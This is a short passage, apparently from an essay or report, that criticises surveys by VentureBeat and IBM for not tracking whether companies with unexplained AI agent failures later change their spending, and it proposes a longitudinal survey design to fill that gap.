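None of these surveys records whether a company had a failure it couldn't explain and then tracks that company's budget. VentureBeat recruits a new group each month, and IBM's question about incidents covers only changes in policy. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers recorded whether engineers had found the cause of each serious failure, then surveyed the same companies again after the next budget round to compare planned and actual spending on the agent that failed.
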